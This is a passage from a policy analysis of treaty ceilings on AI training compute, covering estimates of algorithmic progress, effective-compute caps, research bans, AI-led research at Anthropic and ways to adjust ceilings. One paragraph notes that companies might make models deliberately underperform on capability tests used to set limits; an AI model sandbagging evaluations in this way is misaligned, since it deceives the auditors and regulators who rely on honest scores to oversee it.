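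Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate hides. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that most language models now use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress at the average rate.

### Why newer estimates disagree

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses test results instead of loss, and estimates that better methods and data multiply effective compute by about six each year. It places models on a common capability scale and compares models built with the same recipe to isolate the effect of compute. A tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units. At fixed compute, better methods and data added about 0.30 units a year, the same gain as multiplying compute by about six (0.30/0.39 ≈ 0.77, and 10^0.77 ≈ 6).

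Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, December 2025) reported a much faster rate. Scher studied how quickly developers catch up with a capability once somebody has reached it. For each of 12 scores on an index of widely used benchmarks, Scher tracked the smallest training run that had reached the score so far and fitted a line to its decline. The median rate was 16× a year and a weighted average was 57×. Scher expected a rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

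The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 a year. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that this spread showed the method was unreliable. Shah added that developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute to answer. Shah had first blamed the high result on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, but withdrew that point after Scher reran the analysis without them and still got a median of 16.

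They disagreed less about what would happen next. In September 2025, DeepSeek had reached a score of about 65 with a model trained on 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Shah predicted that a year later someone would reach the same score with around 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A capability that had required nearly four times the compute allowed by MIRI's ceiling would then be achievable well below it.

Other researchers get much lower rates from controlled experiments. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public methods and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a 12-fold gain and the newer methods a 3.7-fold gain. Improving both together gave a gain of about 1.57-fold a year. They suggest that some methods help more in larger runs, and that other benchmarks would have given very different numbers. They also left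 out synthetic data and newly collected sources.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether efficiency gains from better algorithms depend on scale. They removed recent improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most had increased efficiency less than twofold. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient in their smaller runs and 29 times as efficient in larger ones. Extrapolating to the run sizes of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to an early form of transformer increased efficiency 352-fold.

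On this account, much of the apparent progress came from developers using an old invention at a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the changes they considered produced a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. Two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. But the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result relies on extrapolating to about 100,000 times as much compute. The older estimate of the transformer's gain is also in dispute, since Scher and colleagues cite the 2024 study for a 7.2-fold gain and Gundlach and colleagues cite it for a 60-fold gain.

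Ho's best guess is now that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50 times, including gains from post-training. Ho suspects that better data explains much of this growth. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual rate would make the newer methods about a million times as efficient, and the two models' designs don't look different enough to account for that. Capabilities also improved in the year before Ho wrote, even though training compute didn't grow much, so the improvement is hard to explain by scale.

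The last column of this table applies each rate for three years to a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP at the start.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public methods and data in small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected methods, 2012–2023, partly extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10^23 |
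| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark capability, mostly from pre-training | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training | 10-fold | 10^21 |
| MIRI (Scher's guess) | Catching up with a known capability | 20-fold | 1.3 × 10^20 |

At the slowest of these rates, matching a model trained at a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would take about a quarter as much compute three years later. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would take less than 10^22 FLOP after those three years, which is the level below which the MIRI draft requires no approval. If efficiency improved 20-fold a year, one H100 could then do the training in a day and a half.

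The catch-up rate is the most relevant one for a low ceiling, because the parties want to know how soon someone could reproduce an existing frontier model with a permitted run. But this rate probably wouldn't last for years under a treaty. Part of it comes from distilling larger models into smaller ones, and a ceiling would stop developers from training even larger models to distill. Small models could keep catching up with the frontier models that existed when the treaty took effect, but after that they would have no better model to learn from.

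Even a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency would soon make training runs harder to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and about 1,000 in 2024. The cluster would have shrunk well below the size that satellites can reliably find.

### Why a treaty could not cap effective compute

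A treaty could in principle set its ceiling in effective FLOP, so that developers with better methods would be allowed fewer raw operations. Suppose the ceiling is 10^24 effective FLOP with 2025 as the base year, and a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^23 raw FLOP in 2027. At Patel and Han's rate of algorithmic progress, the run counts as 4.9 × 10^23 effective FLOP and is legal. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it counts as 1.8 × 10^24 and is banned. If they improve twentyfold a year, it counts as 8 × 10^25 and is also banned.

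The parties could agree on an official rate of algorithmic progress, but that would only lower the raw compute ceiling on a schedule. To find the true factor for a particular run, inspectors would have to train models with both the base-year methods and the developer's, and compare how much compute each needed for the same result. They would need the developer's code and data, which companies guard closely. They could run only small tests, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that an eightfold gain in a small test might be 29-fold or more in a larger one. Chip logs and power readings would not help, because a chip does the same kind of multiplication whether the method is efficient or not.

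The choice of base method matters as much as the measurements. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use only some of their parameters on each token. The models' efficiency factor grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at two when measured against ordinary transformers. A state with large transformers would want the treaty to use ordinary transformers as the base method, while its rivals would want LSTMs.

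Developers would also have a reason to do badly on any benchmark the treaty used. Companies now have an incentive to tune their models to popular tests, which inflates estimates of progress. Under a cap on effective compute, a low score would give a developer a low efficiency factor and so allow it a larger training run. A developer might therefore leave out training data that would raise its score on the official test.

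Companies have used effective compute in their own safety policies, where these problems are smaller. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, later that year, called for them after every doubling, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase. A company knows its own methods and can run the comparisons itself, and if it misestimates effective compute, it tests a model somewhat early or late.

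Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's policy included an informal estimate, with no supporting reasoning, that gains from post-training were threefold a year. Effective compute is not among the three measurements that Anthropic proposed in September 2026 for tracking the pace of AI development from outside.

### How little compute an invention takes

A ceiling on raw FLOP might by itself slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much they have needed for 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier models. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train all the models in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

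Six of them appear below. The H100 figures are conversions at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on one H100 | Hardware used, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 2.5 hours | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic network design | 4 × 10^19 | 11 hours | 0.08 |
| AdamW (2018) | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.8 × 10^19 | 5 hours | 0.3 |
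| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps values inside the network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 38 hours | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the memory for training among many chips | Negligible | – | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Does the same calculation with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 7 days | 2.5 |

Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible FLOP. Some of these are faster ways of doing a mathematically identical calculation, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that they worked. Testing them could still take a lot of hardware.

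Barnett counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting them to eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably won't slow it much in rival states either.

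The treaty ceilings would restrict research even less than Barnett's caps, because they apply to each training run rather than to all the experiments behind an innovation combined. Training GPT-2 took less than 10^22 FLOP, so about half of the innovations would not have reached even the MIRI draft's approval threshold, let alone its ceiling.

This may change as experiments grow. Excluding innovations that took negligible FLOP, compute per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed about 2.1-fold. If those trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. Caps at that level might slow progress, though Barnett expects researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that need less compute to test.

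The study has other gaps. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and later teams often use far more resources to check that an idea works at scale, so an innovation takes more resources than the figures suggest. The list also leaves out post-training and any innovations the leading companies have kept secret. But the researchers who developed the listed innovations had no particular reason to economise, so they might have managed with less.

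Gundlach and colleagues are more hopeful that limits on compute would slow progress. If the largest gains appear only in large runs, a ceiling would block those gains and keep researchers from discovering which ideas work at that scale. Barnett's numbers fit this view. A researcher could have tested the transformer in 11 hours on one H100, but its full value became clear only later, in runs thousands of times larger. However, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate only to about 10^22 FLOP. Even if they are right, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would still allow all the gains that appear in runs up to that size, so it seems unlikely to stop methods from improving.

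### Banning the research instead

Scher and colleagues therefore want to keep the factor from growing at all. Their draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts methods for training outside monitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or "controlled". States could allow controlled activities but would have to monitor them. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. They could still develop AI for specific uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate models.

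Scher and colleagues give three reasons. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to monitor shrinks to a third of its size each year. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. A single invention like the transformer could also use up two years of safety margin with little warning. Finally, an approach other than today's neural networks might need far less compute, in which case the ceiling would offer no protection.

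The list of approved techniques connects this ban to the ceiling. In any run above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would check that the developer used only methods that existed before the agreement. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. The list would not apply to smaller runs, and MIRI admits it is betting that nobody could build superintelligence with less than 10^22 FLOP and secretly developed methods.

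American and Chinese officials would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Watching the 5,000 might slow the next advance considerably, but somebody outside that group could still make it, and Barnett's figures suggest that an outsider could afford the experiments.

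Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and not all of the precedents are encouraging. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this rule violates freedom of speech. The United States also restricted the export of cryptography as a military technology, but largely stopped doing so in 1996. Cryptography seems closer to AI research than bomb design does, because it too is mathematics and software with many civilian users.

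The line between general and specific research would be hard to draw. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, dealt mainly with machine translation, which the draft would presumably treat as a specific use. A rule that allowed translation research could therefore have permitted the most important general method of the past decade, and one strict enough to prohibit it would cover much of computer science. If Patel and Han are right about where the gains come from, the approved list would also have to cover data selection and filtering, and inspectors would have to examine datasets as well as code.

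Another objection is that a government able to track researchers and monitor computing could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development is worse, since it could leave superintelligence in the hands of a few people at one company. This reply assumes that superintelligence will arrive fairly soon. Someone who thinks it is far off would see the agreement as giving up some freedom of research for very little benefit.

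A state could also run a secret research programme. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that states may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors, which causes distrust even where no forbidden research is going on. It would be hard to recruit many leading researchers unnoticed, which gives rivals some reassurance. Barnett still thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Given the estimates above, that seems right for a low ceiling, even though such restrictions would be much harder to verify than the ceiling.

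### When AI systems do the research

The plan for verifying a research ban assumes that people do the research, which is becoming less true. Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

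IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the share of its AI research and development led by Claude. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation. Because Claude was judging its own maker's use of AI, the exact percentage deserves some caution. But the share rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, which is too large a rise for generous grading alone to explain, provided that Anthropic graded both months in the same way.

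Progress does not necessarily speed up when AI does a larger share of the work. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If methods would otherwise improve threefold a year, they would improve about 5.2-fold (3^1.5) with research at 1.5 times the speed, and ninefold at double the speed. These are upper estimates, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, and AI does not make the chips faster. Ho expects this bottleneck to be strong, but not strong enough to rule out a rapid feedback loop in which AI systems improve their successors. The bottleneck may not apply to improvements in data. Patel and Han relay a remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could find many such improvements just by trying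 different datasets.

The problem with the MIRI draft is that it would let companies keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. A year later, one company's model was leading a quarter of the company's research. Inspectors can interview 5,000 people about their work, but a government with a secret programme could have copies of a model do the research instead, on chips that the treaty allows it to use for inference.

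In *The Closing Window*, Barnett concludes that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could automate the research. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people use models for as well as how they train them. That is a much larger task, since a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

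## Fixed, scheduled and indexed ceilings

A ceiling fixed at 10^24 FLOP permits more capable models each year that methods improve, whether people or AI systems make the improvements. Drafters can accept this or provide for the ceiling to change.

A fixed ceiling is a number in the treaty text, which the parties can change only by amending the treaty. A scheduled ceiling changes on dates or at a rate written into the text, for instance by halving every January. A ceiling revised by decision stays the same until a conference, agency or official changes it. An indexed ceiling follows a formula tied to a measurement, such as the least compute anyone has used to reach a certain test score. A developer can calculate today what a scheduled ceiling will be in 2030. It can't do this for an indexed ceiling, because it knows the formula but not the future measurements, or for a ceiling revised by decision,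 which has no set formula.

### Five years of threefold progress

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as MIRI assumes. Over five years it falls by a factor of 3^5, or 243. A ceiling fixed at 10^24 FLOP would then permit a model as capable as one that needed about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. The parties would have to lower the ceiling by the same factor, to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, to hold the permitted capability constant.

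The last column of this table shows how long 16 H100s, the most that could go undeclared under the MIRI draft, would take to reach the lowered ceiling.

| Years since the start | What a fixed 10^24 ceiling permits, in FLOP at the starting methods | Ceiling that holds capability constant | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
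| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 80 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

If the years are counted from late 2025, the fixed ceiling would by the fifth year permit a model equivalent to one from a run about half the size of 2025's largest, so it would no longer serve MIRI's aim of keeping capability well below the frontier. The lowered ceiling would still serve that aim, but someone with a small, undeclared cluster could exceed it in a few days.

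A higher starting ceiling delays the problem but doesn't solve it. Breaking a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP within 90 days takes about 129,000 H100s. If that ceiling fell by two-thirds each year, fewer than 10,000 would be enough after about two years and four months, and satellites can't reliably find clusters that small. After five years, about 530 would be enough.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a method of enforcement stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first as a ceiling falls. Monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones from the factory hold up better because inspectors deal with each chip individually. The cost of both still rises as more people become able to break the rule. A falling ceiling would therefore stay enforceable for longer if states had registered nearly all their chips before it fell far.

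The limit on undeclared clusters would fall too, from 16 H100s to about a fifteenth of one, which is slower than a good gaming card. Barnett thinks compute-based controls would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

How soon this happens depends on the rate of progress. Threefold a year is the bottom of the range Barnett cites, and 60-fold is the top. At 60-fold, a ceiling that held capability constant would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in less than 14 months. At the 1.57-fold rate that Patel and Han measured, the same fall would take about ten years. At that rate, a fixed ceiling would loosen less than tenfold in five years, and drafters could allow for that by starting a little lower.

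### The case for leaving the number alone

A fixed ceiling is easy to understand, and companies can plan around it. It also gives the parties no occasion to renegotiate. In each renegotiation, any party can demand concessions in return for agreeing, or refuse and leave.

Scher and colleagues cite the START treaty of 1991 as one precedent for a numerical limit. It allowed each side 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. That limit meant much the same after a decade, because the destructive power of a warhead did not grow rapidly. A fixed limit on FLOP would become looser over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability by roughly a factor of three each year.

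A fixed ceiling would still slow progress, because it would stop the growth in raw compute and leave only the improvement in methods. Before a ban, the compute in the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. If methods were also improving threefold a year, the effective compute of those runs was growing 12- to 15-fold. Threefold growth might be slow enough for an agreement meant to last a year or two, but over ten years it would multiply the effective compute allowed under the ceiling by about 59,000.

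Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, so their proposal relies on a ban on research. Officials could check whether the ban was working by testing the models that developers trained under supervision below the ceiling. If models trained with the same compute kept improving, officials could propose a lower ceiling.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which applies ideas from banking regulation to AI, raises a different objection to fixed thresholds. They encourage companies to plan around them. This is a serious problem for a reporting rule, because a company can avoid scrutiny by stopping just below the threshold. It matters less for a ban, because the purpose of the treaty is to keep training runs below the ceiling. When a ceiling is about to fall, companies also have an incentive to train as large a model as possible before it does.

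### Schedules and the end of a pause

A schedule could lower the ceiling by a factor of three each year without further votes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ones in steps by the late 1990s. The parties later agreed to phase them out completely, and on an earlier timetable. In setting the schedule, they only had to consider how fast industry could switch to substitutes, because a tonne of a given chemical does the same damage in any year. Parties setting a schedule for compute would have to predict how fast methods will improve.

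If the parties wrongly predict how fast training methods will improve, the error compounds each year. Suppose they lower the ceiling threefold a year, from 10^24 FLOP to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. If methods actually improved tenfold a year, developers could train models equivalent to 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the starting methods, 37 times what the parties had meant to allow. If methods improved only 1.57-fold a year, developers would be limited to about a seventh of the intended level.

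A schedule can also raise the ceiling. The rules posted online in 2023 would raise it very slightly every day, to avoid a sudden increase in capabilities when a pause ends. If a ceiling stayed at 10^24 FLOP for five years and the parties then abolished it, companies would still have their data centres, and one of them might go straight to a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That run would use the same methods as the best model until then, but 500 times as much compute. At the pace before the ban, effective compute would have taken more than two years to grow that much. The jump could be larger if companies had kept buying chips during the pause to run their existing models.

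If the ceiling instead rose from 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP over the five years, it would increase by about a third of a percent a day. Each new model could be only slightly larger than the last, so developers and inspectors would probably encounter a new danger in a mild form and could then stop raising the ceiling. The rules would also let a board of experts lower the ceiling quickly when somebody discovered a more efficient method. If methods became three times as efficient each year and the board exactly offset this, the ceiling in raw FLOP would rise only about 16 percent a year, even though the permitted capability would grow about 3.5-fold each year.

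This is a good argument for ending a pause gradually, but it doesn't require the ceiling to rise from the first day. The parties could keep the ceiling fixed until they were satisfied that larger models were safe, then raise it slowly. A daily rise written into the treaty would eventually let developers train dangerous models, whether or not anyone had learned to control them.

The best reason to start raising the ceiling early is that a pause may end without agreement. Under the treaty that Miotti and Wasil drafted in 2023, any party could withdraw with six months' notice, after which no ceiling would bind it. The higher the ceiling was by then, the smaller the jump in training compute would be.

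### Changing the number by decision

Most of the drafts rely at least partly on somebody's judgement.

| Draft | Who changes the ceiling | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft treaty | A conference of the parties, later an agency | At least one review a year |
| Rules posted online in 2023 | A schedule raises it; a board of experts can lower it | A small rise every day; cuts "very rapid" |
| Aguirre | An international agency | No timetable |
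| Scher and colleagues | The head of the technical body, then the Executive Council | At once for 30 days, then only if no council member objects |

The 2023 draft treaty describes its thresholds as imperfect proxies and says that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. The parties would meet in Geneva to review the ceiling, but the draft sets no voting rule. The plan in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human would let the agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. The agency could raise it only if doing so met a safety standard such as provable guarantees.

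Scher and colleagues propose letting the Director-General of the technical body change the ceiling immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The same power would cover the size limit for undeclared clusters and the boundaries of forbidden research. Any change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. Thirty days is long enough to halt a run that has already begun, but if either government then blocked the change, the old ceiling would return and the developer could start again.

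The default that applies when the parties disagree matters as much as who decides. If the ceiling stays fixed until all parties agree to change it, a state that wants more capable models can block any reduction, and improving methods will let it train them with the same amount of compute. If the ceiling falls on a schedule until all parties agree to stop, that state has to persuade the others. Drafters worried mainly about dangerous training should prefer the falling ceiling, though states with large AI industries would be less likely to sign an agreement that includes one.

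The EU case shows that officials can move slowly even when nobody has a veto. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the European Commission could change its 10^25 threshold on its own authority and would brief governments on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies some of the regulatory burden. A year later, the threshold had not changed. Crossing it only brings extra duties, so governments would presumably fight harder over a limit on what their companies could build at all.

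*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends reviewing such thresholds at least once a year. It compares them with export control lists, which can become too loose, or too strict, for instance when they restrict items that anyone can already buy on the open market. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, want regulators to check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating. With threefold yearly progress, a ceiling would loosen by about 20 percent between these checks and by 200 percent between annual conferences.

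### Tying the ceiling to an index

An index would hold states to their original agreement to forgo models beyond a certain capability, and nobody could weaken the ceiling by stalling over revisions to it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a similar approach. They reject capability tests as the ceiling itself but would use a broad set of them to recalibrate a ceiling in FLOP. Suppose the best model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 60 on these tests when the treaty begins, and somebody later reaches 60 with 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The ceiling would then fall to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

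A single efficient model could therefore lower the limit for the whole world. If its developer kept the method secret, everyone else would have to stop at 2 × 10^23 FLOP with their older methods and build worse models than they could have built the year before. The developer would be better off hiding the result, as it would be under a cap on effective compute.

A proposal for US regulation has the same weakness. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested requiring companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses, for example 70 percent to serving customers and 25 percent to safety research. The government would adjust the shares according to a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The paper warns that companies might make their models underperform on purpose, but expects auditors to catch this by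 training the models further on the tested tasks and by having AI systems review the companies' research records. That may work for auditors who have an employee's access to an American company. Chinese officials would be unlikely to get the same access to American companies, or American officials to Chinese ones, and each government would suspect the other's low scores.

An indexed ceiling could also make lawful activity illegal. If the ceiling were lowered to match threefold yearly progress, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 7.6 × 10^23 in 90 days. A developer who began a 90-day run at exactly the permitted size would exceed the limit before finishing, unless the treaty applied the ceiling in force on the starting date. A university that trained a model of 5 × 10^23 FLOP every year would have to stop after the first year. Existing models would need an exemption, or each reduction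 in the ceiling would outlaw more of them.

Holding capability constant may also be stricter than necessary. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency improvements determine only the fastest rate at which a threshold might have to fall. A given capability can become less dangerous if people use AI for defence, for example to repair software before attackers find the flaws, or if societies learn to cope with it in other ways. Regulators may also discover that models they had feared are harmless. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should be able to change even a threshold that moves automatically.

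*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* offers a compromise taken from Basel III, the international banking rules. Regulators can make banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast. They consult a published figure, the gap between the ratio of credit to GDP and its long-run trend, but do not have to follow it. The paper proposes a similar "Capability Surge Index" for AI, whose inputs would include scores on standard tests and the number of models that crossed declared danger levels. A coordinator would have to respond to the index in public but would keep the final decision. The proposal concerns safety buffers, but a treaty body could set a ceiling in the same way. A government that blocked a cut to the ceiling would at least have to explain why it rejected the published figure.

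Whatever the formula, the parties would need to set a floor for the ceiling, because nobody could verify compliance with a ceiling that was too low. For the MIRI draft, 10^22 FLOP is a natural choice, since an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach that total in a week. With threefold yearly progress, an indexed ceiling starting at 10^24 FLOP would reach that floor after a little more than four years. If the ceiling kept falling after that, compliant states would give up more and more training, while states that cheated would run almost no risk of being caught.

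### Following the largest run

A regulator can also tie a threshold to the largest training run so far, which requires no capability tests. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold of a tenth of that run's compute.

Indexing the threshold to the largest training run so far works well for reporting rules. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. They expect the number of new models above each fixed threshold to increase every year, but only 14 to 16 new models a year to fall within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. An indexed threshold rises with the largest run, so models that would have been exceptional a few years earlier no longer need review.

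That forecast assumes that companies keep training larger models, but a ban would stop the growth that raises the threshold. The largest runs of late 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a ban on runs above a tenth of the largest so far would have started at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If everyone complied, no run would set a new record, and the ceiling would never rise. As methods improved, developers could still train more capable models under it, as they could under a fixed ceiling.

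Small changes in wording would produce very different results. If the formula used the largest run of the past 12 months, the old record would drop out after a year, leaving no lawful run above 5 × 10^25. The ceiling would then fall to 5 × 10^24 or less, and by at least another factor of ten each year after that, regardless of how fast methods improved. Four years after the treaty began, it would be no higher than 5 × 10^21. If the treaty instead allowed runs up to twice the size of the largest so far, each new record would permit a larger one, and ten successive doublings would raise the ceiling about a thousandfold.

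Training runs that violate the treaty or take place outside it could also raise an indexed ceiling. If the ceiling were a tenth of the largest run and a state outside the treaty trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling would rise to 5 × 10^26 FLOP for everyone. A secret run by a party would have the same effect once others discovered it. To prevent this, the treaty would have to count only lawful runs or set the ceiling at a tenth of a named run, which would make it a fixed ceiling.

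## Gains from post-training and from running models longer

Developers can still get more from an existing model under a ceiling on training compute, whether the ceiling is fixed or moves. They can train the model a little further, using a small fraction of the original compute. They can also run it longer on each problem, give it tools, or run many copies together, all without changing its parameters.

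### Measuring the gains in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared improvements made after training by their compute-equivalent gain, which they defined as the factor by which an unimproved model's training compute would have to rise to match the improved model's test score. This can differ from the compute saved at a fixed score if a technique helps large models more than small ones.

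In one example, OpenAI researchers had a model write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the best. A model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier outscored one with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the method was worth at least a 26-fold increase in training compute. Training the verifier took only 0.05 percent of the pre-training compute, but writing and grading 100 solutions meant that each answer took about 200 times as much compute.

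The table gives some of their other estimates. The last column multiplies each technique's share of pre-training compute by the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pre-training | Cost of each answer | Extra training for Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times | None |
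| A program that has the model try, criticise and revise its code | More than 10 | None | 80 times | None |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times | 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Practice with a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged | 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged | 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
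| Training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best. Most of the gains are also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. On tests where extra pre-training barely helps, the ratio becomes absurdly large. One extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million for combining cleaned data with voting among answers. The gains in different rows can't be multiplied together, because techniques that help with the same task probably overlap. Developers have since made many of these techniques standard, so current models already have much of the benefit.

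### Reasoning training

The largest gain since then has come from reasoning training, in which a model practises working through problems at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was the first prominent model of this kind. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared o1 at its highest effort setting with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of school competition questions. They estimate that the reasoning training probably used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and believe that the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference.

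But OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and the compute figures are partly guesses. DeepSeek R1-Zero is better documented. It scored 10 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition when its reinforcement learning began and 71 percent after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that this training used a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, DeepSeek-V3. Pre-training used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the reinforcement learning used roughly 6 × 10^23, six times the MIRI draft's post-training ceiling.

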